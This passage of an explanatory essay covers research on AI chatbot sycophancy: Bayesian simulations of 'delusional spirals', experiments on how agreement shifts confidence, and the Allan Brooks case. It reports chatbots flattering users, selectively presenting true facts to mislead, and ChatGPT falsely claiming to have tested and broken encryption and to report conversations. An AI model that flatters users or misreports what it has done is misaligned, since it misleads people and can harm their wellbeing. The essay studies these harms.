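The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that the chatbot follows the sycophantic rule in a given round. It ranges from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always sycophantic). Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates. They call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes 99% confident in the falsehood at any point in the 100 rounds.

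Bayes' rule says how far each reply should move her. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the reply if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the reply if it is false)

Chandra and colleagues first simulate a trusting user, who believes the chatbot is always impartial. She therefore thinks a report of vaccine harm has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Dividing 3/5 by 2/5 gives 1.5, so each such report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5.

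### Twelve replies to certainty

A belief of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Each reply for the falsehood multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she needs twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it to pass 99%. Eleven bring her odds to 1.5^11, or about 86 to 1, and twelve bring them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

With an impartial chatbot, evidence for the truth arrives more often, so her chance of ever getting that far in the wrong direction is only about 0.8%, and slightly less within 100 rounds.

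With a chatbot that always panders, the chance is 50%. No real evidence reaches the user, so the truth has no influence on where she ends up, and she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. PPC Land, an advertising news site that covered the simulation, attributes the outcome to whichever opinion she happens to voice first. The first opinion matters a great deal but doesn't settle the question, because she may voice the other one in the next round. Working through the rules round by round gives these chances:

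| Replies for the falsehood, minus replies against | User's belief in the falsehood | Chance that she goes on to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |
| 6 | 92% | over 99.9% |

When replies supporting the false opinion outnumber those opposing it by three, the user is still only 77% sure of it. But she now states it in about three rounds out of four. Each time she does, the reply supports it, which makes her more likely to state it again.

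Partial sycophancy produces a weaker version of the same loop. At a rate of 0.5, the same calculation gives about a 31% chance of a catastrophic spiral, and Chandra and colleagues found a significant increase over the impartial chatbot even at 0.1. As a rough guide to real products, they cite Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%. Those figures don't translate directly into π. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that models in those tests were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases and switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7%. In some of the other sycophantic cases, the models may have rightly accepted a correction.

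### Flattery and random error

A chatbot that makes things up at random can also mislead a trusting user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that fabricates just as often, but regardless of what the user has said, to separate the effect of flattery from that of fabrication. It caused some catastrophic spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more at every rate above zero.

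Pandering is more likely than random invention to strengthen a belief the user already leans toward. Suppose a user is 92% confident in a falsehood and the chatbot invents every reply. If it picks sides at random, its next reply is as likely to lower her confidence as to raise it. If it always panders, its next reply has a 92% chance of raising it. Over 100 rounds, random inventions would make about 23% of users certain of the falsehood by luck, compared with 50% for pandering.

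Batista and Griffiths prove a related result for a less sycophantic chatbot. It produces examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most supportive reply, and the user treats these examples as new evidence. Suppose she is 60% sure of a hypothesis, and the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5 as before. The next reply has a 52% chance of supporting the hypothesis (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which would raise her confidence to 69%, and a 48% chance of opposing it, which would lower her confidence to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average exactly 60%.

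A large group of such users would therefore learn nothing on average. But a user who keeps proposing the same hypothesis keeps receiving examples that fit it, and grows steadily more certain. Batista and Griffiths point out that this happens even to an unbiased user if she mistakenly believes the chatbot is sampling from the world. They also tested the idea on people.

### Why true facts are enough

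Developers often try to prevent fabrication by having a chatbot search for documents and cite them. Chandra and colleagues model this with a chatbot that can report only evidence it collected. Under the sycophantic rule, it reports whichever of its two pieces of evidence better suits the user. Spirals were less common than with either kind of fabrication, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was significant even at a rate of 0.1.

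Selecting which evidence to report works because the chatbot usually has a piece that supports the user's view. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She gets a true but misleading report the other 64% of the time. If she says that vaccines are safe, she gets a misleading report only when both pieces point to danger, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

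An undecided user states each opinion half the time, so 40% of the reports she gets are misleading, the same share an impartial chatbot would give her, and at first she tends to drift toward the truth. But at 90% confidence in the falsehood, 59% of the reports she gets are misleading. On average, the chatbot's selected facts lead her back to the truth if her confidence in the falsehood is below about 71%, and further away if it is higher. If the chatbot always panders, about 15% of trusting users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, even though every report they receive is true. That is about 20 times as many as with an impartial chatbot.

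The simulation may understate the effect of selecting facts, because its chatbot has only two to choose from. With ten, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one supported the falsehood, so the chatbot could please the user almost as freely as one that makes things up. A chatbot connected to the web has far more than ten pages to choose from on a subject like vaccine safety. Web search may greatly reduce false statements, as it did for most subjects in HalluHard, but do little to prevent this kind of selection.

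### A user who expects flattery

Chandra and colleagues simulate a second user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, as she might after a public awareness campaign. She knows both rules but not how often the chatbot follows each. At the start, she considers every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot's sycophancy rate.

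On average this works well. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she infers that it is a flatterer, ignores most of what it reports and stays near 50%. If it often contradicts her, she infers that its reports contain information and moves toward the truth. But the averages conceal a few conversations that go wrong. The results for all four pairings, compared with a chatbot that is never sycophantic, are:

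| | Trusting user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that fabricates | More spirals at every rate from 0.1, reaching 50% at a rate of 1 | Slightly more spirals at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then a decline from 0.6 |
| Chatbot limited to true facts | Fewer spirals than with fabrication, but an increase from 0.1 upward | Slightly more spirals at rates from 0.2 upward |

The informed user does much better than the trusting one in both rows. Surprisingly, the factual flatterer misleads her more often than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than fabrication.

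Suppose the user states each opinion half the time. An impartial chatbot supports what she has just said 50% of the time, a factual flatterer 74% of the time and a fabricating flatterer every time. An impartial chatbot would support her ten times in a row in only one of 1,024 conversations, so she can soon detect the fabricator. But an impartial chatbot would support her at least seven times out of ten in 17% of conversations, so she can easily mistake the factual flatterer for an impartial one.

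The second reason is that a chatbot that panders using only true facts still provides some information. One that always fabricates to please her provides none, and once she realises this, her belief stops moving. But supportive facts are somewhat easier to find if her fear of vaccines is justified. Even if she knew for certain that the factual chatbot always panders, each piece of support should therefore multiply her odds that the fear is justified by 1.3 (0.84 ÷ 0.64). She is right to keep listening, though she can still be misled by chance.

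When the chatbot fabricates in at least 80% of rounds, random fabrications mislead the informed user more often than flattering ones do. She can detect flattery because it follows her own opinions, but random fabrications have no such pattern, and she receives too few true reports to identify them.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor operates. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor instead orders an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones,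 and reports the results honestly. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge makes no error of reasoning and still convicts 30 innocent people. However, the prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief in guilt across all 100 defendants. It is still 30%, because the judge sees a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and no chance for the other 40. By choosing which evidence to collect, the prosecutor can raise the judge's belief just enough to convict in more cases, but can't make the judge nearly certain of guilt in most of them.

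### How ideal is the ideal reasoner?

The paper's title says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". The trusting user is an ideal Bayesian only in the narrow sense that she applies Bayes' rule without error. She is certain that the chatbot is impartial, so no amount of flattery can change her mind about that. Bayes' rule is a method for combining evidence with assumptions, and it doesn't protect people whose assumptions are false.

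The paper's answer to this objection is the informed user, who is a better test of the claim. Her risk is far smaller than the trusting user's. PPC Land points out that the vertical axis on the graph of her results ends at 1.5%, while the axis for the trusting user runs to 60%.

There is a mathematical reason for that. If a user weighs evidence correctly and vaccines are safe, each honest report has a 3/5 chance of dividing her odds on danger by 1.5 and a 2/5 chance of multiplying them by 1.5. The average multiplier is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5, which is exactly 1, so odds that start at 1 still average 1 at every later point. They can reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99, because otherwise the average would be higher than 1. The same limit applies to the informed user if her risk is averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible, though her risk is above 1% at some rates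 and below it at others.

So a reasoner who understands her source can be misled, but not often, and even an honest source would occasionally mislead her. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures together can reduce the effect to a small increase over the rate with an impartial chatbot. They argue that small increases still matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". This is a fair point about rare harms in general, but the simulated rates apply to people who spend 100 rounds on a question they were undecided about at the start, and far fewer than a billion users do that.

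The paper also treats the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on human robustness, so that if even she can spiral, it is no surprise that ordinary people do. This argument holds for the informed user but not for the trusting one, because someone who responded less to each reply could be safer than the trusting user. A person who let each supportive reply multiply her odds by only 1.1 would need a lead of 49 replies to reach 99%, instead of 12.

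*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion from its own model. In that model, users who know how much a chatbot slants its advice can correct for the slant and recover the underlying information, much as employers do with letters of recommendation. The amount of sycophancy then makes no difference. Sycophancy distorts decisions only when it exceeds what users are used to, or when users are naive about it. In the paper's experiment with 1,500 people, sycophantic advice brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

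The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both imply that a naive user is at risk, and they differ mainly in how well they assume other users know the chatbot's habits. Users can also correct for a slant only if the chatbot's output contains some information, and a chatbot that only fabricates provides none. Which model fits real users depends on how quickly they learn how much to trust a source. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn this very slowly without feedback.

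The user's even starting odds also matter. Chandra and colleagues say that they chose the settings somewhat arbitrarily, and that a user who starts out more confident in the truth spirals less often, although the pattern across conditions stays the same. If a trusting user begins 90% sure that vaccines are safe and talks to a fabricating chatbot that always panders, her chance of becoming certain that they are dangerous is less than one in a thousand. She will almost always become certain that they are safe, because she keeps voicing that opinion.

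The simulation therefore explains how a chatbot can turn a leaning into a conviction better than it explains how someone comes to believe what they once would have thought absurd. A real user might come to such a belief by suggesting ideas she doesn't yet believe, or by moving through a series of claims, each only slightly stranger than the last. But the simulated user considers one fixed question and states an opinion only in proportion to her belief in it.

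### Evidence from outside

None of the four steps allows the user to consult anyone else, whereas most people have friends, colleagues and search engines.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add evidence to a different model of the same process. Two forces act on the user's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds she gives to the false view. Her ordinary tendency to switch between the two views pulls her toward the middle. The other force is feedback, whose strength, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. If she is equally prone to switch in either direction, at a rate *r*, the feedback has no lasting effect when *a* is below 2*r*. Above that threshold, the middle becomes unstable and her belief settles on one side or the other. With *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 2, it settles at about 90% confidence.

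Because *a* is a product, either the user or the chatbot can break the loop. A user who is indifferent to flattery brings *a* close to zero however much the chatbot echoes her. Strong enough evidence for the truth can also overturn a settled false belief. But the evidence in these equations comes from pages the chatbot retrieves. If the chatbot selects pages to suit her, the evidence strengthens the loop instead, as it does for Chandra and colleagues' factual flatterer. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equations to data from people, but Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of mutual influence to real chat logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion*.

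Evidence that the chatbot had no part in choosing could lower a user's confidence in a falsehood, but she would need more of it when the chatbot's replies had a larger lead. Suppose the trusting user asks an independent source that is right 90% of the time, and it contradicts the falsehood. That should divide her odds on the falsehood by nine. If she asks when the chatbot's replies have a lead of three, her confidence falls from 77% to 27%. If she waits until the lead is twelve, it falls only from 99% to 94%, and she would need three independent sources to contradict the falsehood before she thought it was probably untrue.

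## What agreement does to people's confidence

Simulated users become certain because their creators programmed them to update on every reply. To find out what real people do, researchers vary how agreeable a chatbot is and then ask its users what they believe. The results are easy to misread because agreement can change several things. The teacher with the daylight theory might become more confident that daylight improves essays, become more confident in her own perceptiveness as a teacher, or just like and trust the chatbot more. Only the first, confidence in a claim, is part of the definition of a hallucination spiral, and people can like an agreeable assistant without becoming surer of what they discussed with it.

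### Guessing a number rule

Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing other sequences. The rule was "increasing numbers", but people tended to guess something narrower, such as "increasing even numbers", and tested it with sequences that fitted, such as 8-10-12. Those sequences also fitted the true rule, so each "yes" seemed to confirm the narrow guess.

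In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The researchers recruited 557 people online. Everyone saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They then saw a second sequence and a third, and gave a new guess and rating each time. Suppose someone guessed "even numbers that go up by two". What she saw next depended on her group:

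- **Confirming:** a sequence that fitted both her guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12.
- **Disconfirming:** a sequence that broke her guess but obeyed the true rule, such as 2-8-14.
- **Random:** the next item on a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever she had guessed. It might have been 40-6-18.
- **Default:** whatever GPT-5.1 chose when it had no instructions about how to pick sequences.

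The same example can be very strong evidence or none, depending on how it was chosen. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 100 and she is considering only two rules, her own and "any three even numbers". Her rule allows 48 sequences and the other allows 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50). If someone picked 8-10-12 at random from the sequences that obey the rule, it had a 1 in 48 chance of coming up under her rule and a 1 in 125,000 chance under the other. Seeing it should multiply her odds on her own rule by about 2,600. But if the AI picked 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, it could have done so under either rule, so her odds shouldn't change.

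A random sequence, by contrast, would almost certainly expose her mistake, since only one in 2,600 of the sequences that the true rule allows goes up by two. The results followed this pattern:

| Group | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

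Random sequences probably work better than disconfirming ones because they eliminate more possible rules at once. After seeing 2-8-14, someone could switch to guessing "even numbers that go up in equal steps", but 40-6-18 rules out both equal steps and increasing order.

The increases in confidence are small next to the decreases, and the table also implies that participants were already confident before the AI chose anything. Ratings can't go below zero, so the random group must have started at an average of at least 56.8. Everyone saw the same first sequence, 2-4-6, so the other groups presumably started at about the same level. The default group would then have finished at an average of 62 or more, although only 5.9% had found the rule. Most of that unwarranted confidence came from 2-4-6 and their own first guess. The AI added about five points, and its main effect was to leave out examples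 that would have made them doubt their guess.

The gap in discovery between the random and default groups is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the confirming and disconfirming groups (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that ordinary GPT-5.1 raised confidence about as much as an AI told to confirm every guess, but their test counted any difference of up to 11.3 points as equivalent, which is twice the default group's whole increase. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. These missing ratings can't explain much of the random group's fall in confidence, because even if all the missing people had kept their original confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

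A fifth group talked to an AI that was told to validate them enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which sequences to show. Of that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise did more harm than GPT-5.1's ordinary behavior.

The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer. They also depended on the AI for every example, whereas the teacher could check her mark book. But people who can search for themselves often search narrowly. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Leung and Urminsky showing that people type queries such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't notice that this biases what they find.

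### One-sided facts and mixed advice

People usually come to a political discussion with firmer views than they have about the rule behind 2-4-6. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's views on gun control and to question a second group's, and it had no instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. Before and after the discussion, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

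*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity. These effects are modest, and the larger ones occurred only when the chatbot was instructed to validate or challenge users.

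The third experiment separated facts from validation by having chatbots agree or disagree with people, either with facts about the issue or without any. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation by itself mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number puzzle, in which the harm came from the choice of examples, and the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misleads users by selecting which true facts to present.

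The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann provides the best evidence against the worry. Each participant completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much to invest. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

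Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. For the more sycophantic version, that share was 77%, and the gap stayed about the same as without a chatbot. The extra sycophancy only cancelled the benefit of the advice. However, Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

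After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were still more confident that they had made the best decision, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference. But they were not more confident that their *initial leaning* had been right. Their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added confidence was warranted. If researchers had asked only "how sure are you now?", they would have recorded the same rise and could have mistaken it for the start of a spiral.

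The most likely reason agreement misled people in the number puzzle but not here is that 38% of the considerations went against the user. People can still learn from hearing five arguments for their view and three against it, but they learn nothing from seeing only sequences that fit their guess. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how much people's choices converged than the chatbot's agreement or flattery. The tasks also came with full instructions, and many were unfamiliar, so people weren't strongly attached to their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to a person's identity.

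Agreement can also do harm by leaving an error in place. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) measured novices' beliefs about how things worked before and after they used a chatbot for problem-solving tasks. It found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic one did. As in the number puzzle, much of the difference was in whether people lost confidence in their wrong beliefs.

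### Feeling in the right

A quarrel with a friend raises questions about both the facts and one's own character. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such disputes in three preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plan before collecting data) with 2,405 people. News coverage often gives the smaller total of 1,604 people, which comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint with the same title that covered two of the experiments.

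In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

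| Experiment | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, eight-turn chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average rating with the sycophantic reply minus the average with the other reply. In the live chat, the average rating was 25% higher with sycophantic replies, which implies averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2 out of 7. People also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. In it, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

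These are the largest effects of agreement in any of the experiments, but they compare a chatbot that endorsed people's conduct with one that disapproved of it. There was no neutral chatbot, and no group went without a chatbot. If everyone began at about 4.7, the sycophantic chatbot raised the rating by half a point and the critical one lowered it by half a point, but if everyone began at 5.2, agreement changed nothing and criticism caused the whole one-point difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't settle how much of the difference came from agreement.

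The rating also doesn't show whether someone who moves from 4 to 5 has become surer of her position or has changed her view of how the blame should be shared. In the live chat, nobody could say what the right answer was, because the researchers deliberately prompted people to recall ambiguous conflicts, according to the preprint. Some of those who came to feel more in the right may have been right. It is easier to establish that the chatbots would have taken their side either way. Across 11 models, replies affirmed the user in 51% of the forum cases where other people had agreed that the user was at fault.

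Rathje and colleagues measured people's confidence in themselves more directly. People who talked to the validating chatbot rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversation had been about politics. These ratings don't measure confidence in any particular claim. An inflated view of one's own intelligence might make a person less inclined to check claims, which would contribute to a spiral, but the researchers didn't test this with a later task.

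### Liking the assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) shows that approval and belief can differ widely. The researchers tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the "soft-sycophantic" version to affirm the user before raising concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" version never to contradict the user. The baseline version had no special instructions. Each version talked with a simulated user who repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7%.

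They then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three statements, such as "A four-day workweek should become the standard". When asked whether it had treated their viewpoint respectfully, people gave the objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 and the hard-sycophantic version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26).

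People may have given the objective version low scores because they disliked its manner more than its disagreement, which would be less worrying than a preference for falsehood. Its instructions told it to be direct, keep things brief and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of manner from that of disagreement. Even the objective version scored on the respectful side of neutral, since 3 on this scale means "neither agree nor disagree" and 4 means "agree". The study also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one.

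Participants' beliefs changed much less than their feelings about the assistant. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions, even though one version was a chatbot built to agree with everything. If agreement were a strong cause of confidence, that version should have raised confidence more than the others.

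One possible difference was how often confidence fell. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 9.7% with the hard-sycophantic version and 3.6% with the baseline. Each version had about 150 discussions, so the gap between the objective version and the baseline was roughly 20 discussions against 5. The hard-sycophantic result is not what one would expect if agreement protects confidence, and the overall test narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined. In a companion study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably either.

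Other experiments also found that people dislike contradiction, but not that they prefer a sycophantic chatbot to an ordinary one, which may already be about as agreeable as most people want. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more than the critical one and were 13% more willing to return to it. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. In comparisons with ordinary chatbots, however, neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Sun and Wang (2025), in an experiment with 224 people, found that sycophancy from an already friendly chatbot made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

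A person doesn't need to like or trust a source to be swayed by it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants thought a human had written the reply and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it was a human trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly, but the sycophantic reply made both groups feel more in the right to a similar extent. A user who is skeptical of a chatbot's praise may therefore still underestimate how much it influences her.

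### Whether confidence climbs from turn to turn

A spiral requires confidence to build as the conversation goes on. All of these studies except the imagined disputes involved an exchange over several messages or rounds, but they mostly measured beliefs only at the end, or once before and once after:

| Experiment | Length | When participants rated their belief or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Three rounds, about 5 minutes in all | Every round |
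| Rathje and colleagues | One short discussion | Before and after |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About nine messages over 3 minutes per task | After |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Eight turns | After |
| Naveed and Fain | 3.4 exchanges per discussion on average | Before and after |

A rise in confidence between two measurements could be a steady climb, or a jump after the first friendly reply with no change after that. Only a steady climb would suggest that a conversation ten times as long would have a much larger effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to chatbots about six or seven tasks, but each task was a new question, so the results can't show whether confidence in one claim builds up.

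The effect sizes don't suggest that confidence escalates rapidly. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a single supportive reply raises a trusting user's confidence from 50% to 60%. A whole conversation with Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot raised people's certainty about gun control by four points. The comparison is rough, because certainty about gun control is not a probability, and people who have argued about it for years have less room to become more certain than someone with a new idea. Still, if people responded to each reply as strongly as the simulated user does, the conversations should have had a larger effect.

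The number puzzle comes closest to testing a spiral, because each guess in the confirming group determined the next example, which then influenced the next guess. Batista and Griffiths report only the change from the first round to the third. Participants also gave a rating in the second round, so the data could show whether the 9.5-point increase came in one step or two, though even two steps would be a very short spiral.

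## False discoveries made with a chatbot

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from Ontario with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He came to believe, wrongly, that the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments. Most of the theory was too vague to be right or wrong.

The case is unusually well documented because Brooks kept the transcript, which is more than a million words long. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the case in *The New York Times*, and Futurism, a technology news site, relayed their findings. Milton (2026) gives a longer account in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks is suing OpenAI, so his later descriptions of how he felt deserve some caution, but the transcript shows what he and the chatbot wrote at the time.

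### From a hunch to a framework

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. He said mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He then wondered whether numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages of his first question, ChatGPT credited him with ideas that advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper".

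So far Brooks had only a question, but over the next few days it took on the outward features of a theory, starting with a name. According to Futurism, he and the chatbot settled on "chronoarithmics", partly for its "strong, clear identity". When Brooks later mistyped this as "chromoarithmics", the chatbot used the new spelling without comment. A mathematician with a definite theory in mind would probably have queried the change, since "chromo-" refers to colour and "chrono-" to time.

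ChatGPT also presented the idea with headings, bullet points and mathematical symbols, and suggested applying it to the knapsack problem. The task is to choose the items with the most total value that fit within a weight limit. Computers can solve it, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. ChatGPT proposed letting the items' values and weights change over time. That is a different problem, and a good solution to it might not help with the original.

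Brooks had no training in computer science, so ChatGPT guided him through running code that took hours on his old laptop. The code did real computation, but he couldn't tell what it tested. By the evening of 8 May, the replies were describing the framework as worth patenting and licensing to technology companies.

According to forum discussions, similar cases often begin when someone explores a vague idea with a chatbot out of curiosity, not taking it very seriously, and the chatbot tells them it is the key to physics or consciousness. This resembles the ordinary "misbelief" described earlier, except that Brooks repeatedly raised his doubts.

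### Claimed checks and requests for reassurance

By mid-May, ChatGPT had claimed that the theory solved cryptographic test puzzles, and then that it defeated modern encryption altogether. Brooks wrote to experts that his system had "successfully breached" standard algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. ChatGPT also claimed to have tested the work against real benchmarks and, later, to have decoded a radio signal from deep space. By then the context was full of reported successes, and the next reply could continue from them.

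Brooks asked the chatbot for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, according to Futurism. On the first night, he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. On 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It said no and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real".

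These were good questions, but every answer came from the same context as the theory. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcript, measured how one-sided the answers were. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, he used classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. Milton reports that in one conversation of more than 200 messages, 86% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement and 91% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These figures come from automatic labels on one part of the transcript, and other parts may differ.

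Brooks noticed the flattery, and once asked the chatbot whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. It replied cheerfully that it did, which comforted him for a while. Unlike the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, he seems not to have discounted what the chatbot reported.

Brooks also sought opinions outside the conversation, but most of those he got were not independent of it. He sent four old friends screenshots that contained only ChatGPT's description of the theory, and they were enthusiastic. He described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein *if* it were viable. The same could be said of any sufficiently grand claim, including a false one. His brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, it replied with a long message that included a section on why he was not having delusions of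 grandeur.

Brooks's case meets the four conditions for a hallucination spiral. Nobody asked him to rate his confidence during the work, but his actions suggest it rose. He decided to apply for a patent, paid for a subscription to continue the work, and on 15 May warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The rise was uneven, since after sending the warnings he was still asking whether he had lost his mind. The case shows that the whole sequence can occur in one person, which the short experiments on agreement could not show, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

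### What ended it

On 24 May, Brooks opened a new conversation with Gemini. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so he described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT replied that the discoveries were false after all.

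His confidence may already have been weakening. He had written to dozens of researchers about a message from aliens, and none had answered. He could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but not why all the junior researchers did. He then abandoned the theory quickly, which is unusual for a psychiatric delusion.

Adler's expertise did not fully protect him from being misled by the same transcript. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no way for ChatGPT to report a conversation. But Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Adler found the chatbot's false assurances to Brooks so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. The company also told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how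 ChatGPT replies to people in distress.

Another user, James, believed he had to rescue his chatbot. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he recognised his own situation while reading about Brooks in *The New York Times*.

### Mistaking the chatbot's ability for one's own

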